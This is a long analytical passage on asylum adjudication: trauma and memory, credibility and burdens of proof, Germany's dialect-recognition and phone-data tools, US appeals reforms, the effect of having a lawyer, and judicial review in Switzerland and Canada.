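Every participant's account changed. Counting new information as a discrepancy, there were on average 32 discrepant details for every 100 details in the first interview, with individuals ranging from 1 to 65. One man first said that military police had "slapped" his group around and later said that they had been badly beaten. Peripheral details changed more than central ones, although this difference was weaker in some statistical tests.

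Longer gaps between interviews were associated with many more discrepancies among people with severe post-traumatic stress (a correlation of 0.70), but not among the others. If this holds generally, a slow asylum system makes its most traumatised applicants look less truthful. But the researchers had not predicted the result, and the groups were small. The Bosnians also waited 159 days on average, compared with 29 for the Kosovans, so differences between the nationalities may have contributed.

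Other research also suggests that memories of danger are unstable. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies reports that 59 Gulf War veterans filled in a checklist of experiences one month and two years after their return, and 52 changed at least one answer. More than a third changed their answer on whether they had faced an extreme threat to their safety, and as many switched from yes to no as from no to yes. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, a review of clinicians' statements, describes a 75-year-old Congolese woman who compressed events from several years into what seemed to be a few months.

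Inconsistency may still be useful evidence. Herlihy and colleagues had no comparison group of people inventing a story, and liars may contradict themselves more often or about more central facts. But all 39 truthful people in the study produced discrepancies, so a discrepancy alone does not show that someone is lying. An adjudicator would need to know how many discrepancies, and of what kind, are unusual for a truthful person. In Forced Migration Review's *The failures of a ‘model’ system*, Evans Cameron notes that Canada gives its adjudicators hundreds of thousands of pages about conditions in other countries, but not one page of research on how people think and act.

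### Why disbelief is hard to overturn

Reviewers in many legal systems defer to the first decision-maker on credibility, because that person saw and heard the applicant while the reviewer has only a transcript. Reviewers may therefore let a finding stand even if they suspect it was wrong.

A hearing is valuable because the person conducting it can ask follow-up questions and clear up misunderstandings, which a reviewer working only from papers, as in Australia's Fast Track, cannot do. But if demeanour barely helps anyone detect lies, the fact that the first decision-maker watched the applicant is a poor reason to defer to their findings. That decision-maker may only be more confident. Evans Cameron says that confidence in spotting liars grows with experience, while accuracy does not.

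Impressions are also hard to challenge because adjudicators may not record them. In the Canadian study, adjudicators cited hesitancy in only 3 of the 89 decisions and suspicious mannerisms in 2. They may have learned not to rely on such impressions, or they may still rely on them and then support their conclusions with discrepancies in dates, so that an applicant can respond only to the discrepancies.

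Evans Cameron's *The Wrong Mistake* (2018) collects cases in which Canada's Federal Court overturned refusals because the adjudicator had ignored or misread psychiatric evidence. In one, the adjudicator disregarded a psychiatrist's warning that formal questioning could bring back traumatic memories, and said the claimant had shown no problems in how she testified, although the hearing had stopped and she had gone to hospital, sobbing and unable to breathe properly. The court has also condemned circular reasoning in which an adjudicator rejects a claim of trauma because the testimony is confused, then refuses to accept trauma as an explanation for the confusion.

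In these cases, an expert report gave the judge evidence that did not depend on the adjudicator's impression. Getting one takes money, time and usually a lawyer who knows it will matter. The court has sometimes faulted adjudicators for ignoring trauma even without such a report. But the chapter selects cases in which judges intervened, so it cannot show how often judges do so.

### Which mistake the law should prefer

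Even a careful adjudicator with good research will often be unsure. Evans Cameron argues that in such cases the law should prefer the less harmful mistake, which in her view is protecting someone who does not need it. She compares this to criminal law, where the prosecution must overcome a jury's doubts because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

Burdens and standards of proof determine which mistake is more common. The standard is how convinced the decision-maker must be, and the burden determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose that officials decide 1,000 claims, half of them genuine, and can sort them by the strength of the evidence:

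| Evidence | Claims | Genuine | Not genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Evenly balanced | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Weak | 300 | 30 | 270 |

If applicants bear the burden of proof, officials grant only the strong claims, wrongly refusing 230 people and wrongly granting protection to 30. If the government bears it, officials also grant the balanced claims, wrongly refusing 30 people and wrongly granting protection to 230. Both rules produce 260 errors, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either.

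The choice then depends on how much worse a wrong refusal is. Suppose it is *k* times as bad as a wrong grant, and a claim has a probability *p* of being genuine. Refusing the claim causes an expected harm of *pk*, and granting it causes an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so granting is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is one half if both mistakes are equally bad. It falls to about 9 per cent if a wrong refusal is ten times as bad, which is the ratio in the criminal-law maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. At that threshold, officials would have to grant even the weak claims in the table, which have a 10 per cent chance of being genuine.

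Evans Cameron would have officials accept a claim unless the case against it is decidedly more persuasive. She does not propose a ratio, and she expects officials to go on refusing many people. In her account, some Canadian judges worry more about returning refugees to persecution and others about rewarding people who do not deserve it, and their rulings have left adjudicators free to choose between two bodies of law. That would help explain why grant rates differ so much between adjudicators.

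Evans Cameron also objects to how Canadian adjudicators handle doubt about a claimant's allegations. They first decide which allegations are probably true, then assess the risk as if those were certain and the rest were false. Suppose an adjudicator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a man deserted from an army that executes deserters. The man faces roughly a 40 per cent chance of death, but the adjudicator will find that he did not desert and so faces no risk on that account. She compares this with deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom, where someone who thinks it is probably edible would want to know how probable that is before eating it.

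Her proposal has two problems. A more generous rule might attract more weak claims, which would raise the number of wrong grants above the figure in the example. The rule also helps only if the adjudicator has doubts. An adjudicator who is wrongly certain that a woman is lying will refuse her no matter who bears the burden of proof.

Software might reduce such overconfidence. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, suggest that statistical tools could show decision-makers how uncertain their predictions are. But they warn that more doubt would only hurt claimants unless the law changes first, because many countries' rules resolve doubt against the claimant.

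Developers of software that judged truthfulness directly would need accounts known to be true or false, which asylum authorities can seldom supply. A model trained on past credibility findings would learn to predict whom officials disbelieve, including people they disbelieve wrongly.

### Germany's dialect-recognition software

The software at Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has the narrower task of identifying an applicant's dialect. An applicant without a passport describes a picture into a telephone for about two minutes in their own language. A program compares the recording with models of different dialects and reports how well it matches each, for example 73 per cent Levantine Arabic, 7 per cent Kurdish and 5 per cent Turkish. Developers can test the program properly because they can obtain recordings of people whose dialect is already known.

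BAMF has used the tool since 2017. It ran 9,923 analyses in 2020 and 15,052 in 2021, about half of them in 2021 on Syrians, according to the federal government's answer to parliament, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. The program correctly recognised about 80 per cent of Arabic samples in tests up to 2020, and about 85 per cent after BAMF first retrained it in 2021. It did worse on newly added languages, with rates of 73 per cent for Dari and Farsi and 78 per cent for Pashto. By late 2023 the rate for Arabic was 87 per cent, according to a later government answer, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*.

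These rates may compare well with those of human experts. The journalist Mrkaja (2025) reports in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* that Tobias Bocklet, a researcher who has worked with the project since 2023, put the program's accuracy at 86 per cent and that of human experts at just under 77 per cent.

Even when the software has a high recognition rate, most of the people it contradicts can be telling the truth. In the first half of 2023, BAMF ran 22,947 analyses, and 19 per cent of the reports did not support what the applicant had said. Suppose that the program is right 87 per cent of the time and that 80 of every 1,000 applicants lie about their origin. It would contradict about 70 of the liars and about 120 of the 920 truthful people. The total of 190 in 1,000 matches the published 19 per cent, and nearly two-thirds of them would be truthful.

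This is only an illustration, because the 87 per cent comes from tests on Arabic and a report that gets the dialect wrong may still fit the applicant's story. If the program were right 95 per cent of the time, the same 19 per cent would imply that only about a fifth of the applicants it contradicted were truthful. An official therefore needs an error rate for the applicant's own dialect, measured under realistic conditions. When members of parliament asked for error rates, the government replied that there was no error rate in that sense, because the result is only an indication of origin.

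Differences between nationalities suggest that one overall rate is not enough. In the first half of 2022, reports failed to support 3 per cent of claims to be Moroccan and 29 per cent of claims to be Syrian. More people may have falsely claimed to be Syrian because Syrians had a good chance of protection, or the program may have struggled with the variety of speech in Syria. For Yemenis, the figure rose from 9 per cent in 2021 to 72 per cent in early 2022. The calculation may have included very few Yemenis, but the program also had no separate model for Yemeni Arabic.

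Dialects also cross borders. An official told the sociologist Stephan Scheel that people speak alike on both sides of the border near Daraa, a Syrian city close to Jordan. Even a perfect recognition program could not show which side an applicant came from. Mark Liberman, who heads the consortium that supplied most of the training data, told Mrkaja that people often mix languages and dialects, and that he would want a well-documented quantitative evaluation before trusting such a system. An adviser whose clients are mostly Afghans said that Vietnamese had appeared in some of their results.

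### From an indication to a contradiction

BAMF officials are supposed to treat the result as one indication among several. The German government says the result has no evidential value and can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's origin. The report goes into the file before the interview and helps the official ask specific questions. If it conflicts with the applicant's account, the official is supposed to resolve the conflict in the interview.

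That gives the applicant a chance to respond, but she may face the same problem as claimants in Canada. She has to explain why a program classified her speech as Egyptian, and she is unlikely to know. If the official finds her answer unconvincing, he can cite it in the refusal without relying on the software. The software's result can therefore influence which questions she is asked, and so what evidence is produced, even if a rule says the result itself is not evidence.

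Training could reduce this risk, but according to Mrkaja, training documents obtained by campaigners contain no guidance on interpreting the results, and the researcher Özkul said officials do not learn about the technology's limits.

The authorities have serious reasons for using such tools. An applicant's nationality determines which country's conditions the official must assess, so a mistake about it can make the whole decision wrong. BAMF also says the tools help people without papers to back up their statements. The dialect reports supported the applicant in 81 per cent of cases in early 2023. A supportive report could be valuable to a truthful applicant who has no passport and gives confused answers.

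A program that analyses names looks less useful. It estimates how common an Arabic name is in the country the applicant claims to come from. In the first half of 2023, its reports supported the claimed origin of 24 per cent of applicants, failed to support that of 27 per cent and gave no verifiable indication for the rest. The developer's property rights prevent BAMF from publishing how the program works.

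### Phone data and the 2023 ruling

BAMF also copies data from the phones of applicants without valid passports. The resulting report covers the person's contacts, browser data, locations and account names, the countries they called or messaged most, and the languages of their text messages. It can help or harm an applicant, but 73 per cent of analyses in the first half of 2023 produced nothing usable, according to Mrkaja. The data refuted the person's stated identity in about 3 per cent of cases, according to government figures from 2022. The programme had cost 22 million euros by early 2025.

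Three applicants sued in 2021 with the support of the civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. A Berlin court found the order to unlock a phone disproportionate, and in February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that BAMF had acted unlawfully by not considering less intrusive means first.

BAMF then revised its procedure, which the German federal government described that November. BAMF now checks whether another German authority has already verified the person's documents. If not, a qualified lawyer at BAMF decides whether demanding access to the phone is proportionate. An identity card, a driving licence or even an expired passport can make access unnecessary. A lawyer must also approve any later use of the report in the case.

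BAMF still copies the data before the interview in which it asks applicants detailed questions about their origin. The government argues that waiting would sometimes require a second interview, and that parliament intended the phone check to come first. Parliament later amended the law to distinguish between copying data and analysing it. Sarah Lincoln of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte says that BAMF now stockpiles phone data and so circumvents the ruling. The federal data protection commissioner also considers blanket copying without a proportionality check unlawful.

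The applicants won a ruling on when BAMF may search a phone. Someone whose phone report is wrong still has to explain the error, for example by saying that the phone was second-hand or that a cousin used it to call Iraq.

### What an applicant would need for a rebuttal

To challenge a dialect result, an applicant would need the recording, the full list of scores, the error rate for people who speak as she does, and a linguist to explain what the program missed. BAMF keeps the recordings for ten years after a case ends. But linguists do not recheck the program's results, and only BAMF can order a separate expert report, according to BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), its reply to a freedom of information request. An outside expert bases this report on a new recording of about 30 minutes. This would be a real second opinion, but the government says these reports are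 available only in exceptional cases, and it does not count how many BAMF orders.

In the same reply, BAMF refused to release its data protection impact assessment for the software, arguing that applicants who knew how the program worked could practise the sounds and sentence patterns of a country that would help their claim. This is a reasonable concern about technical details, but a much weaker reason for not publishing error rates by dialect, since knowing that a program is often wrong about Sudanese speakers would not help an applicant imitate them.

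Applicants can contest a dialect report only if they know about it, and BAMF tells them about the test beforehand. It does not tell them about another program, which searches interview transcripts for possible security matters. That program looks for keywords, takes a few sentences around each, and uses a language model to classify the passage. An official decides whether to report the passage, and a central unit checks that report before anything goes to the security agencies. BAMF trains officials not to trust the program blindly, but it keeps no statistics on how often the program is wrong.

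## US immigration appeals: who gets as far as the Board, and what a lawyer changes

The Board of Immigration Appeals could, in principle, narrow the gaps between US immigration judges. If some judges wrongly refuse far more people than their colleagues do, the Board should overturn more of their decisions, and those judges should adjust. Someone who loses at the Board can petition a federal appeals court, which, unlike the Board, is independent of the Justice Department. The court cannot grant asylum and can only send the case back to the Board (Baum 2010, *Judicial Specialization and the Adjudication of Immigration Cases*).

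Most immigration court cases never reach the Board. The Board completed nearly 46,400 cases in fiscal 2026, its highest total in 20 years according to EOIR, while the immigration courts completed about 21 times as many. That ratio is not an appeal rate, because many people had no removal order to appeal and the Board was partly working through older cases. But the gap is large enough that it matters a lot which cases reach the Board.

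### Harsh judges whom the Board seldom corrects

*The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (Hausman, 2016) tested whether appeals even out the differences between judges. The study used records of over two million cases and included only people the government had never detained, to keep the effect of detention out of the comparison.

Within the same court, some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, yet the Board and the federal courts were no more likely to reverse the harsher judges' decisions.

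Hausman's explanation is that people with an arguable appeal against a harsh judge's order rarely filed one. Chance decides who gets which judge, so a harsh judge's extra orders fall on people whom a colleague would have allowed to stay. Many of those people should have had at least an arguable appeal, which makes it less likely that the harsh judges' orders were as sound as anyone else's.

At an early hearing, a person without a lawyer can ask for a continuance (a postponement) to look for one. Lawyers cost thousands of dollars, and it can take months to raise the money or find someone cheaper, as Hausman told Stanford News (2015). Judges who order deportation more often also tend to decide sooner, according to a law firm's summary of the study, Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals*. People who appear before these judges are therefore more likely to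 get a final decision without a lawyer, and often without having applied for asylum or any other permission to stay. People without lawyers seldom appeal, so the Board mostly hears appeals from people who had a lawyer and had applied to stay.

A judge's haste can therefore cause wrong orders and also keep them away from the Board. An invented example shows the effect on the statistics. Two judges each hear 100 cases, assigned by chance:

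| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal orders | 30 | 60 |
| Appeals | 15 | 15 |
| Reversals | 3 | 3 |
| Reversals per appeal | 20% | 20% |
| Reversals per removal order | 10% | 5% |

Suppose Judge A's only mistakes were the three removal orders that the Board reversed. Then 27 of Judge A's 100 people should have been ordered removed, as should about 27 of Judge B's. Judge B ordered 60 removed, so about 33 of those orders were wrong, and the Board corrected 3 of them. A supervisor who looked only at reversals per appeal would conclude that the two judges were equally reliable.

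Or Judge B may have been right, and Judge A may have let too many people stay. The Board would probably hear little about that either, unless the government appealed. The government brought only about 6 per cent of appeals to the Board in fiscal 2005, according to figures Baum cites.

The same problem affects any automated system whose operator judges it by complaints. Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses 10,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 10 win. The agency can truthfully report that 99.9 per cent of its refusals stood, without knowing whether the 9,900 unchallenged ones were correct. Some of the people who didn't appeal may have had stronger cases than those who did. A low appeal rate or a low reversal rate therefore doesn't show that decisions are sound. To find out whether they are, the agency would have to re-examine a sample of refusals that nobody challenged.

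### Errors that nobody is in a position to appeal

Courts may never rule on errors that affect only people who cannot appeal. Hausman (2024) gives the example of the government's duty to translate the asylum application for people who do not speak English. The government has ignored this duty, but nobody has challenged the failure on appeal, because appeals must be in English. No court has directly reviewed the government's failure to provide lawyers for young children in immigration court either. Some federal courts accept such complaints only as part of an appeal against a deportation order, which young children without lawyers will not file.

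The rule on continuances, or postponements, has a similar flaw. As Hausman describes it, the Board would reverse a judge's refusal to postpone a case only if the person proved that the refusal caused actual harm and materially affected the outcome. Someone who never found a lawyer can hardly show what a lawyer would have discovered, so the people best able to prove harm are those who found one anyway and therefore suffered least. Hausman proposes that reviewers consider only whether the person acted reasonably, how much the delay would have inconvenienced the court, and how many postponements the case had already had. He accepts that this would slow the courts down.

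Paperwork stops some people even earlier. When Hausman wrote, a person asking to stay because deportation would cause exceptional hardship to a close American relative had to complete an eight-page form in English and pay a fee or ask the judge to waive it. They also had to give the government's lawyer copies of everything and prove to the judge that they had done so. Interpreters translated for people at hearings, but the courts did not translate the forms. Some judges may have accepted a nearly complete application that others would have rejected, so complicated requirements could also widen the differences between judges' decisions.

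To correct the skewed sample, Hausman proposes that the Board review some randomly chosen decisions as well as those people appeal. The US Social Security system already does something similar. Hausman would start with rulings on continuances. These usually follow a short exchange, so a reviewer can read it quickly, before the ruling has done any damage.

Random review would reach people who don't know how to appeal and give the first fair comparison of judges' error rates. It would work less well for final orders if the Board looked only at the file. If someone never applied for asylum because she didn't know she could, the file may contain nothing about the danger she faces, so the order will look correct.

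### One Board member and no opinion

The Board is under pressure to decide quickly. In 1999, the Justice Department began letting a single member affirm some decisions without a reasoned opinion. In 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft made review by one member the norm and cut the Board from 23 seats to 11. A member who affirms without opinion issues a short standard notice that the result was correct, without explaining which of the applicant's arguments they considered or whether they agreed with the judge's reasons.

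The department wanted to clear a large backlog, and a written opinion may add little when an appeal is plainly hopeless. But the change also made appeals less likely to succeed. Lawyers at Dorsey & Whitney, who studied the reforms for the American Bar Association in 2003, found that the Board granted about one appeal in four before the change and about one in ten afterwards. The way the department chose which members to keep also raised doubts. Baum refers to evidence that it had tried to change the Board's policies by removing particular members.

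Successful appeals may have fallen because members clearing a backlog started with the weakest cases, so the fall does not prove that the Board was missing more errors. The rise in federal court challenges is stronger evidence. Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin (2005), in *Why Are So Many People Challenging Board of Immigration Appeals Decisions in Federal Court?*, found that the share of Board decisions that people took to court rose from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. Even in fiscal 2009, 7,518 such petitions made up 13 per cent of all new cases in the federal appeals courts. Most concerned asylum, because Congress had closed the courts to most other immigration cases in 1996.

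Some of those courts often reversed the Board. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner noted that his court, the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, had reversed the Board in whole or part in 40 per cent of the 136 petitions it had decided on the merits in about a year. The figure was 18 per cent for civil cases that the government was defending.

Other courts seldom intervened. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues examined 4,215 federal appeals court decisions from 2004 and 2005. The Seventh Circuit sent back about 36 per cent of its asylum cases and the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, about 2 per cent. Differences between the cases might explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it. A person's chance of getting a Board mistake corrected therefore depended heavily on where the judge had heard the case.

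A federal court is also a worse place to get an error corrected, because a petition to a federal court does not automatically suspend removal, as an appeal to the Board normally does until the Board rules. The person must ask separately for a stay of removal.

### Ten days, and dismissal by default

The department reduced the Board again in April 2025, from 28 members to 15. The fee for an appeal was 110 dollars until mid-2025 and had risen to 1,030 dollars by April 2026, according to a guide by ILRC (2026), a centre that trains immigration lawyers.

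The interim rule of February 2026 went further than the 1999 and 2002 changes. Under those changes, a member who affirmed without opinion was still supposed to have considered the appeal. Under the new rule, the Board would dismiss every appeal from an immigration judge's decision unless a majority of its permanent members voted to hear it. NIPNLG's *Comment opposing rule seeking to gut BIA* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble as stating that the Board could not decide every case on its merits and did not need to.

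On 8 March, the day before the rule was due to take effect, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside three parts of it in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). As Lerner explains, these were the 10-day deadline, the default dismissal and a provision under which people lose any argument they leave out of their initial notice of appeal. The court did so because the department had not first given the public a chance to comment. Five days later, EOIR's director told judges to stop informing people that they had only 10 days, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

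Other parts of the rule survived. Both sides must file their briefs by the same date, with no chance to reply, according to a June guide by ILRC (2026). A single Board member must decide within 90 days after the record is complete, and a three-member panel within 180 days.

The November final rule restores all three provisions that the court had set aside. The department lost in March because it had not taken comments, which it has now done. The immigration lawyers' group NIPNLG and the organisations that signed its comment also argue that the changes violate the immigration statute and the constitutional right to due process. The March ruling did not settle those arguments, so opponents can still raise them against the final rule.

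Asylum seekers still have 30 days to appeal if the judge decided their asylum application, unless the judge denied it on one of three threshold grounds: that they could go to a safe third country, that they applied more than a year after arriving, or that they had already been refused asylum. A woman who applied 13 months after arriving may therefore have only 10 days, even if the judge found her entirely credible, while a woman whom the judge disbelieved after a full hearing has 30. Late applicants probably include many people who had no lawyer to tell them about the one-year limit, so some of the people who most need time to appeal get the shorter deadline.

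The default dismissal has no such exception in Lerner's account. A single member may dismiss an appeal within 15 days of its filing, unless someone refers the case to the full Board and a majority of the permanent members votes within 10 days to accept it. Fifteen days is hardly enough time to prepare a transcript of the hearing, let alone a brief, so the Board will have to decide whether to dismiss largely from the notice of appeal. Someone writing that notice without a lawyer, in a second language, has to identify every legal error in a hearing she may not have understood.

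The department argues that the rule will speed up decisions and reduce the Board's backlog, as Velázquez (2026) reports in *El DOJ revive el plazo de 10 días para apelar deportaciones*. If most appeals are hopeless, dismissing those quickly would leave members more time for the rest. This works only if members can recognise a strong appeal from a hurried notice, which will be easiest when a lawyer wrote it.

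Advocates quoted by JURIST expect people whose appeals the Board dismisses to turn to the federal courts, and what happened after 2002 suggests that many will. But this is even harder to do without a lawyer than appealing to the Board. If Hausman is right about who appeals, those who reach the federal courts will mainly be people who already had a lawyer.

### What the records show about lawyers

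People in US immigration proceedings may hire a lawyer, but the government does not have to pay for one. *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* (Eagly and Shafer, 2015) examined more than 1.2 million deportation cases decided between 2007 and 2012. Only 37 per cent of people had a lawyer, falling to 14 per cent among those in detention. Charities, law schools and volunteers from large firms represented just 2 per cent of people.

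People with lawyers did much better, partly because they were far more likely to apply for asylum or some other form of relief:

| | Applied for relief | Won relief, of those who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, with a lawyer | 32% | 49% |
| Detained, without a lawyer | 3% | 23% |
| Never detained, with a lawyer | 78% | 63% |
| Never detained, without a lawyer | 15% | 13% |

About 157 of every 1,000 detained people with lawyers won relief, compared with about 7 of every 1,000 without. This gap came more from how many people applied than from how often applicants won. A study of asylum applicants alone would therefore miss much of what lawyers may do.

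Eagly and Shafer also compared people in similar circumstances, adjusting for factors in the court records such as nationality and detention. The odds of applying for relief were 15 times higher with a lawyer, and the odds of winning it were 5.5 times higher. Multiplying the odds by 5.5 would raise a 10 per cent chance of winning to about 38 per cent.

But lawyers may not have caused all of this difference. A lawyer who has time for one more client will prefer someone with a good claim, and may tell someone with no claim to save their money. A person with a good claim also has more reason to borrow money for a lawyer. Court records do not show how strong a claim was before the lawyer took it, so no adjustment based on them can remove this problem. Case length may also contribute, because longer cases give people more chances to find a lawyer, and people with stronger claims may have longer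 cases.

Lawyers' choice of cases could in theory explain the whole gap. If lawyers did nothing except pick the cases that would win anyway, their clients would still win more often than everyone else. A better test is to assign lawyers to people without letting the lawyers choose.

### New York's public defenders

New York came close to doing this. The New York Immigrant Family Unity Project began in November 2013 as a pilot at the Varick Street immigration court in Manhattan, and the city soon paid for it to expand. The project gave a public defender to detained people who had no lawyer at their first hearing and had an income below 200 per cent of the federal poverty line. The defenders did not screen clients for the strength of their cases.

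The Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation that helped to run the project, published an evaluation by Stave, Markowitz and colleagues in 2017. Before the project, 4 per cent of people without lawyers at Varick Street had won the right to stay. Stave and colleagues estimated that 48 per cent of the project's clients would win it.

The increase from about 4 to 48 per cent is strong evidence that lawyers change results. If they only chose cases that would have won anyway, representing the people nobody had chosen should have left their success rate near 4 per cent. The true effect may be smaller, however. Many of the cases were still open, so the 48 per cent is partly a prediction based on finished cases. The comparison group probably also had somewhat weaker claims, because some poor people with good claims had found private or volunteer lawyers before the project and so were not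 in the group. Under the project, similar people might have become its clients.

Other changes may account for part of the increase. In October 2015, in *Lora v. Shanahan*, a federal appeals court gave people in New York the right to a bail hearing after six months in detention. Anyone released could gather evidence more easily, and their case might go to a different judge. The government was also changing its priorities for whom to arrest. But the combined effect of these changes would have to be very large to account for most of the increase. Even if the true rate was 24 per cent, half the estimate, it would still be six times the earlier rate.

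The result may not fully apply to asylum. The project's clients included long-term residents facing deportation for criminal convictions, and their cases often depended on technical questions of law that few people could argue for themselves.

Random assignment would be more convincing still, and studies that used it have not always found that lawyers make a difference. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) randomly chose which of 207 people with unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts were offered free help from Harvard law students. Of those offered help, 76 per cent won, compared with 72 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The offer also delayed their cases by about two weeks.

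Many of the people who were not offered help found it elsewhere, which would have hidden some of the benefit. The hearings were also easier to manage alone, because the judges asked the questions themselves and the facts usually concerned why a person had left a job. In a US immigration court, the government has a trained lawyer and the applicant may not speak English. A lawyer is likely to help more where people have to do more for themselves.

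### Switzerland's free lawyers and short deadlines

Since March 2019, Switzerland has combined a fast asylum procedure with free legal representation for everyone in it. Applicants live in federal centres, and the authorities aim to finish the process, including any appeal, within 140 days. A lawyer from an organisation paid by the government advises the applicant from the start and attends the interviews. If officials intend to refuse the claim, the lawyer sees the draft decision and can comment before they issue it.

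That last step can correct mistakes without an appeal. If an official has confused two dates or overlooked a medical report, the lawyer can point it out while the official can still change the text. But the lawyer has only about a day to do so and must persuade the same authority that wrote the draft.

Every applicant gets a lawyer, so lawyers cannot choose the strongest claims at the first decision. This is fairer than making people find their own lawyer, but it makes the lawyers' effect harder to measure because there is no comparable group without them. The government ran a pilot in Zurich from 2014 and compared it with the ordinary procedure, but the pilot introduced faster decisions and free lawyers together, so the comparison could not separate their effects.

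About a third fewer people appealed in the pilot than in the ordinary procedure. Supporters took this as a sign that decisions had improved and that applicants accepted them more readily. They may be right, since officials may have made fewer mistakes with a lawyer in the room, and a lawyer whom an applicant trusts can explain why a refusal is correct. But appeals could also have fallen because the lawyers decided not to file them.

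Under the 2019 law, a lawyer who thinks an appeal has no prospect of success may decline to bring it, and the free representation then ends. The applicant must appeal within seven working days of the decision, which leaves little time to find another lawyer. The government also pays the organisations a flat fee per case, so they receive nothing extra for the work of an appeal. Most lawyers may judge these cases conscientiously, but their refusals work like a permission stage, and if a lawyer overlooks a good argument, a judge may never consider it.

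Complicated cases are supposed to move to an extended procedure, in which applicants have 30 days to appeal. In June 2020, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that officials had wrongly kept a complex case in the fast procedure and so interfered with the applicant's right to an effective appeal. A lawyer had brought that case despite the short deadline. The Swiss authorities could have independent lawyers reread a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, to estimate how many good cases the lawyers turn down.

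## Canada's Federal Court: needing permission before a hearing

In Canada, an asylum seeker refused by the Immigration and Refugee Board can ask the Federal Court for judicial review, but needs a judge's permission before the court will hear the case. Until December 2012, refused claimants had no other appeal, and about 65 per cent of them applied for review, according to *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017). Unlike US immigration judges, Federal Court judges can serve until they are 75 and lose their posts only for misconduct, so they can grant as many applications as they like without fearing for their jobs.

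### One judge for permission, usually another for the hearing

The first judge reads written arguments from the claimant and the government, then grants or refuses permission without holding a hearing or giving reasons. The test, whether the claimant has a "fairly arguable case", should be easy to meet. *Not Just the Luck of the Draw?* (Liew, Zambelli and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1991 ruling that an applicant with any possibility of success should get the benefit of the doubt. But the judge does not have the Board's file at this stage, so the claimant has to reconstruct it from documents attached to a sworn statement.

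Judges take turns on this work for a week at a time. Mactavish (2015), who did it as a judge, describes it in *The Role of the Federal Court in the Canadian Refugee Determination Process*. She and her colleagues called it "doing boxes" because the files arrived by the boxful. Each judge had to decide 20 applications a day from Monday to Thursday, while also handling urgent requests to stop deportations. In an eight-hour day, that leaves at most 24 minutes for each application.

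If the first judge grants permission, the court schedules a hearing, usually before a different judge. When Mactavish spoke, hearings usually lasted two hours. The judge at the hearing questions the lawyers but does not hear from the claimant, and decides only whether the Board followed a fair process and reached a reasonable decision. The judge seldom considers new evidence about the danger to the claimant. In Norris's example, the judge would not consider a letter containing a death threat, but would usually accept a sworn statement that the Board member had made a racist remark at the Board's hearing. If the claimant wins, the judge normally sends the claim back for another Board member to decide.

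Most claimants could stay in Canada while they waited for the court. The others had to ask a judge to postpone their removal, often at a few days' notice and by telephone. Mactavish found these decisions some of the hardest of her job, because a claimant who lost might have to board a plane within hours.

### Rehaag's two studies

In *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations* (2012), the legal scholar Sean Rehaag examined more than 23,000 applications from 2005 to 2010 to measure how much the outcome depended on the judge. Excluding incomplete applications and those the government did not oppose, judges granted permission in 16 per cent of cases, and about 40 per cent of the claimants who got a hearing won. Individual judges' permission rates ranged from 1.4 to 78 per cent.

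That range overstates the usual difference between judges. In Norris's data from 1995 to 2012, one judge granted permission in 70 per cent of cases, but the next most generous did so in only 28 per cent. Excluding the most generous tenth of judges and the least generous tenth, the rates ran from 7 to 24 per cent. Even within that narrower range, a claimant with the most generous judge was more than three times as likely to get a hearing as one with the least generous. Judges received applications roughly at random, and Norris found no sign that generous judges received stronger ones.

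The court then took steps to make its judges more consistent. *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations (II)* (Rehaag, 2019) tested whether these steps had worked, using over 33,000 court dockets from 2008 to 2016. The average permission rate had risen to 22 per cent, and individual judges' rates now ranged from 5 to 49 per cent. But Rehaag told YFile, York University's news site, that from 2013 to 2016, claimants who were lucky with their permission judge were still more than ten times more likely to succeed than those who were unlucky. He added that a handful of unusual judges could not account for this.

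The gap between judges had narrowed, however. Meurrens Law's *Judicial Review Success Rates on Refugee Matters based on the Judge* gives the overall success rates from Rehaag's charts, counting both stages. Depending on the judge, they ranged from 0.7 to 33.8 per cent in 2008 to 2011, and from 1.8 to 22.8 per cent in 2013 to 2016. The highest rate was about 48 times the lowest in the earlier period and about 13 times in the later one.

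### How Norris separated severity from inconsistency

Permission rates cannot show whether judges agree about which applications are strong. Two judges who each grant permission to 14 per cent of applications might choose the same ones or completely different ones. Norris, an economist, told these situations apart by using the second judge's ruling to check the first judge's.

In his model, every application has a strength, *r*. A judge approves the application if

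*r* > γ + ε

Here γ is the judge's threshold, which measures severity. A judge with a high threshold approves only applications that look very strong. The error ε varies randomly from case to case and averages zero, and its spread measures the judge's inconsistency. Two judges who made no errors and had the same approval rate would approve exactly the same applications. A judge whose errors have a wider spread more often approves weak applications and refuses strong ones.

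In this model, an application's strength is how strong it looks to judges on average, not whether the claimant is telling the truth. An inconsistent judge is therefore one who ranks cases differently from colleagues, even if the colleagues are wrong.

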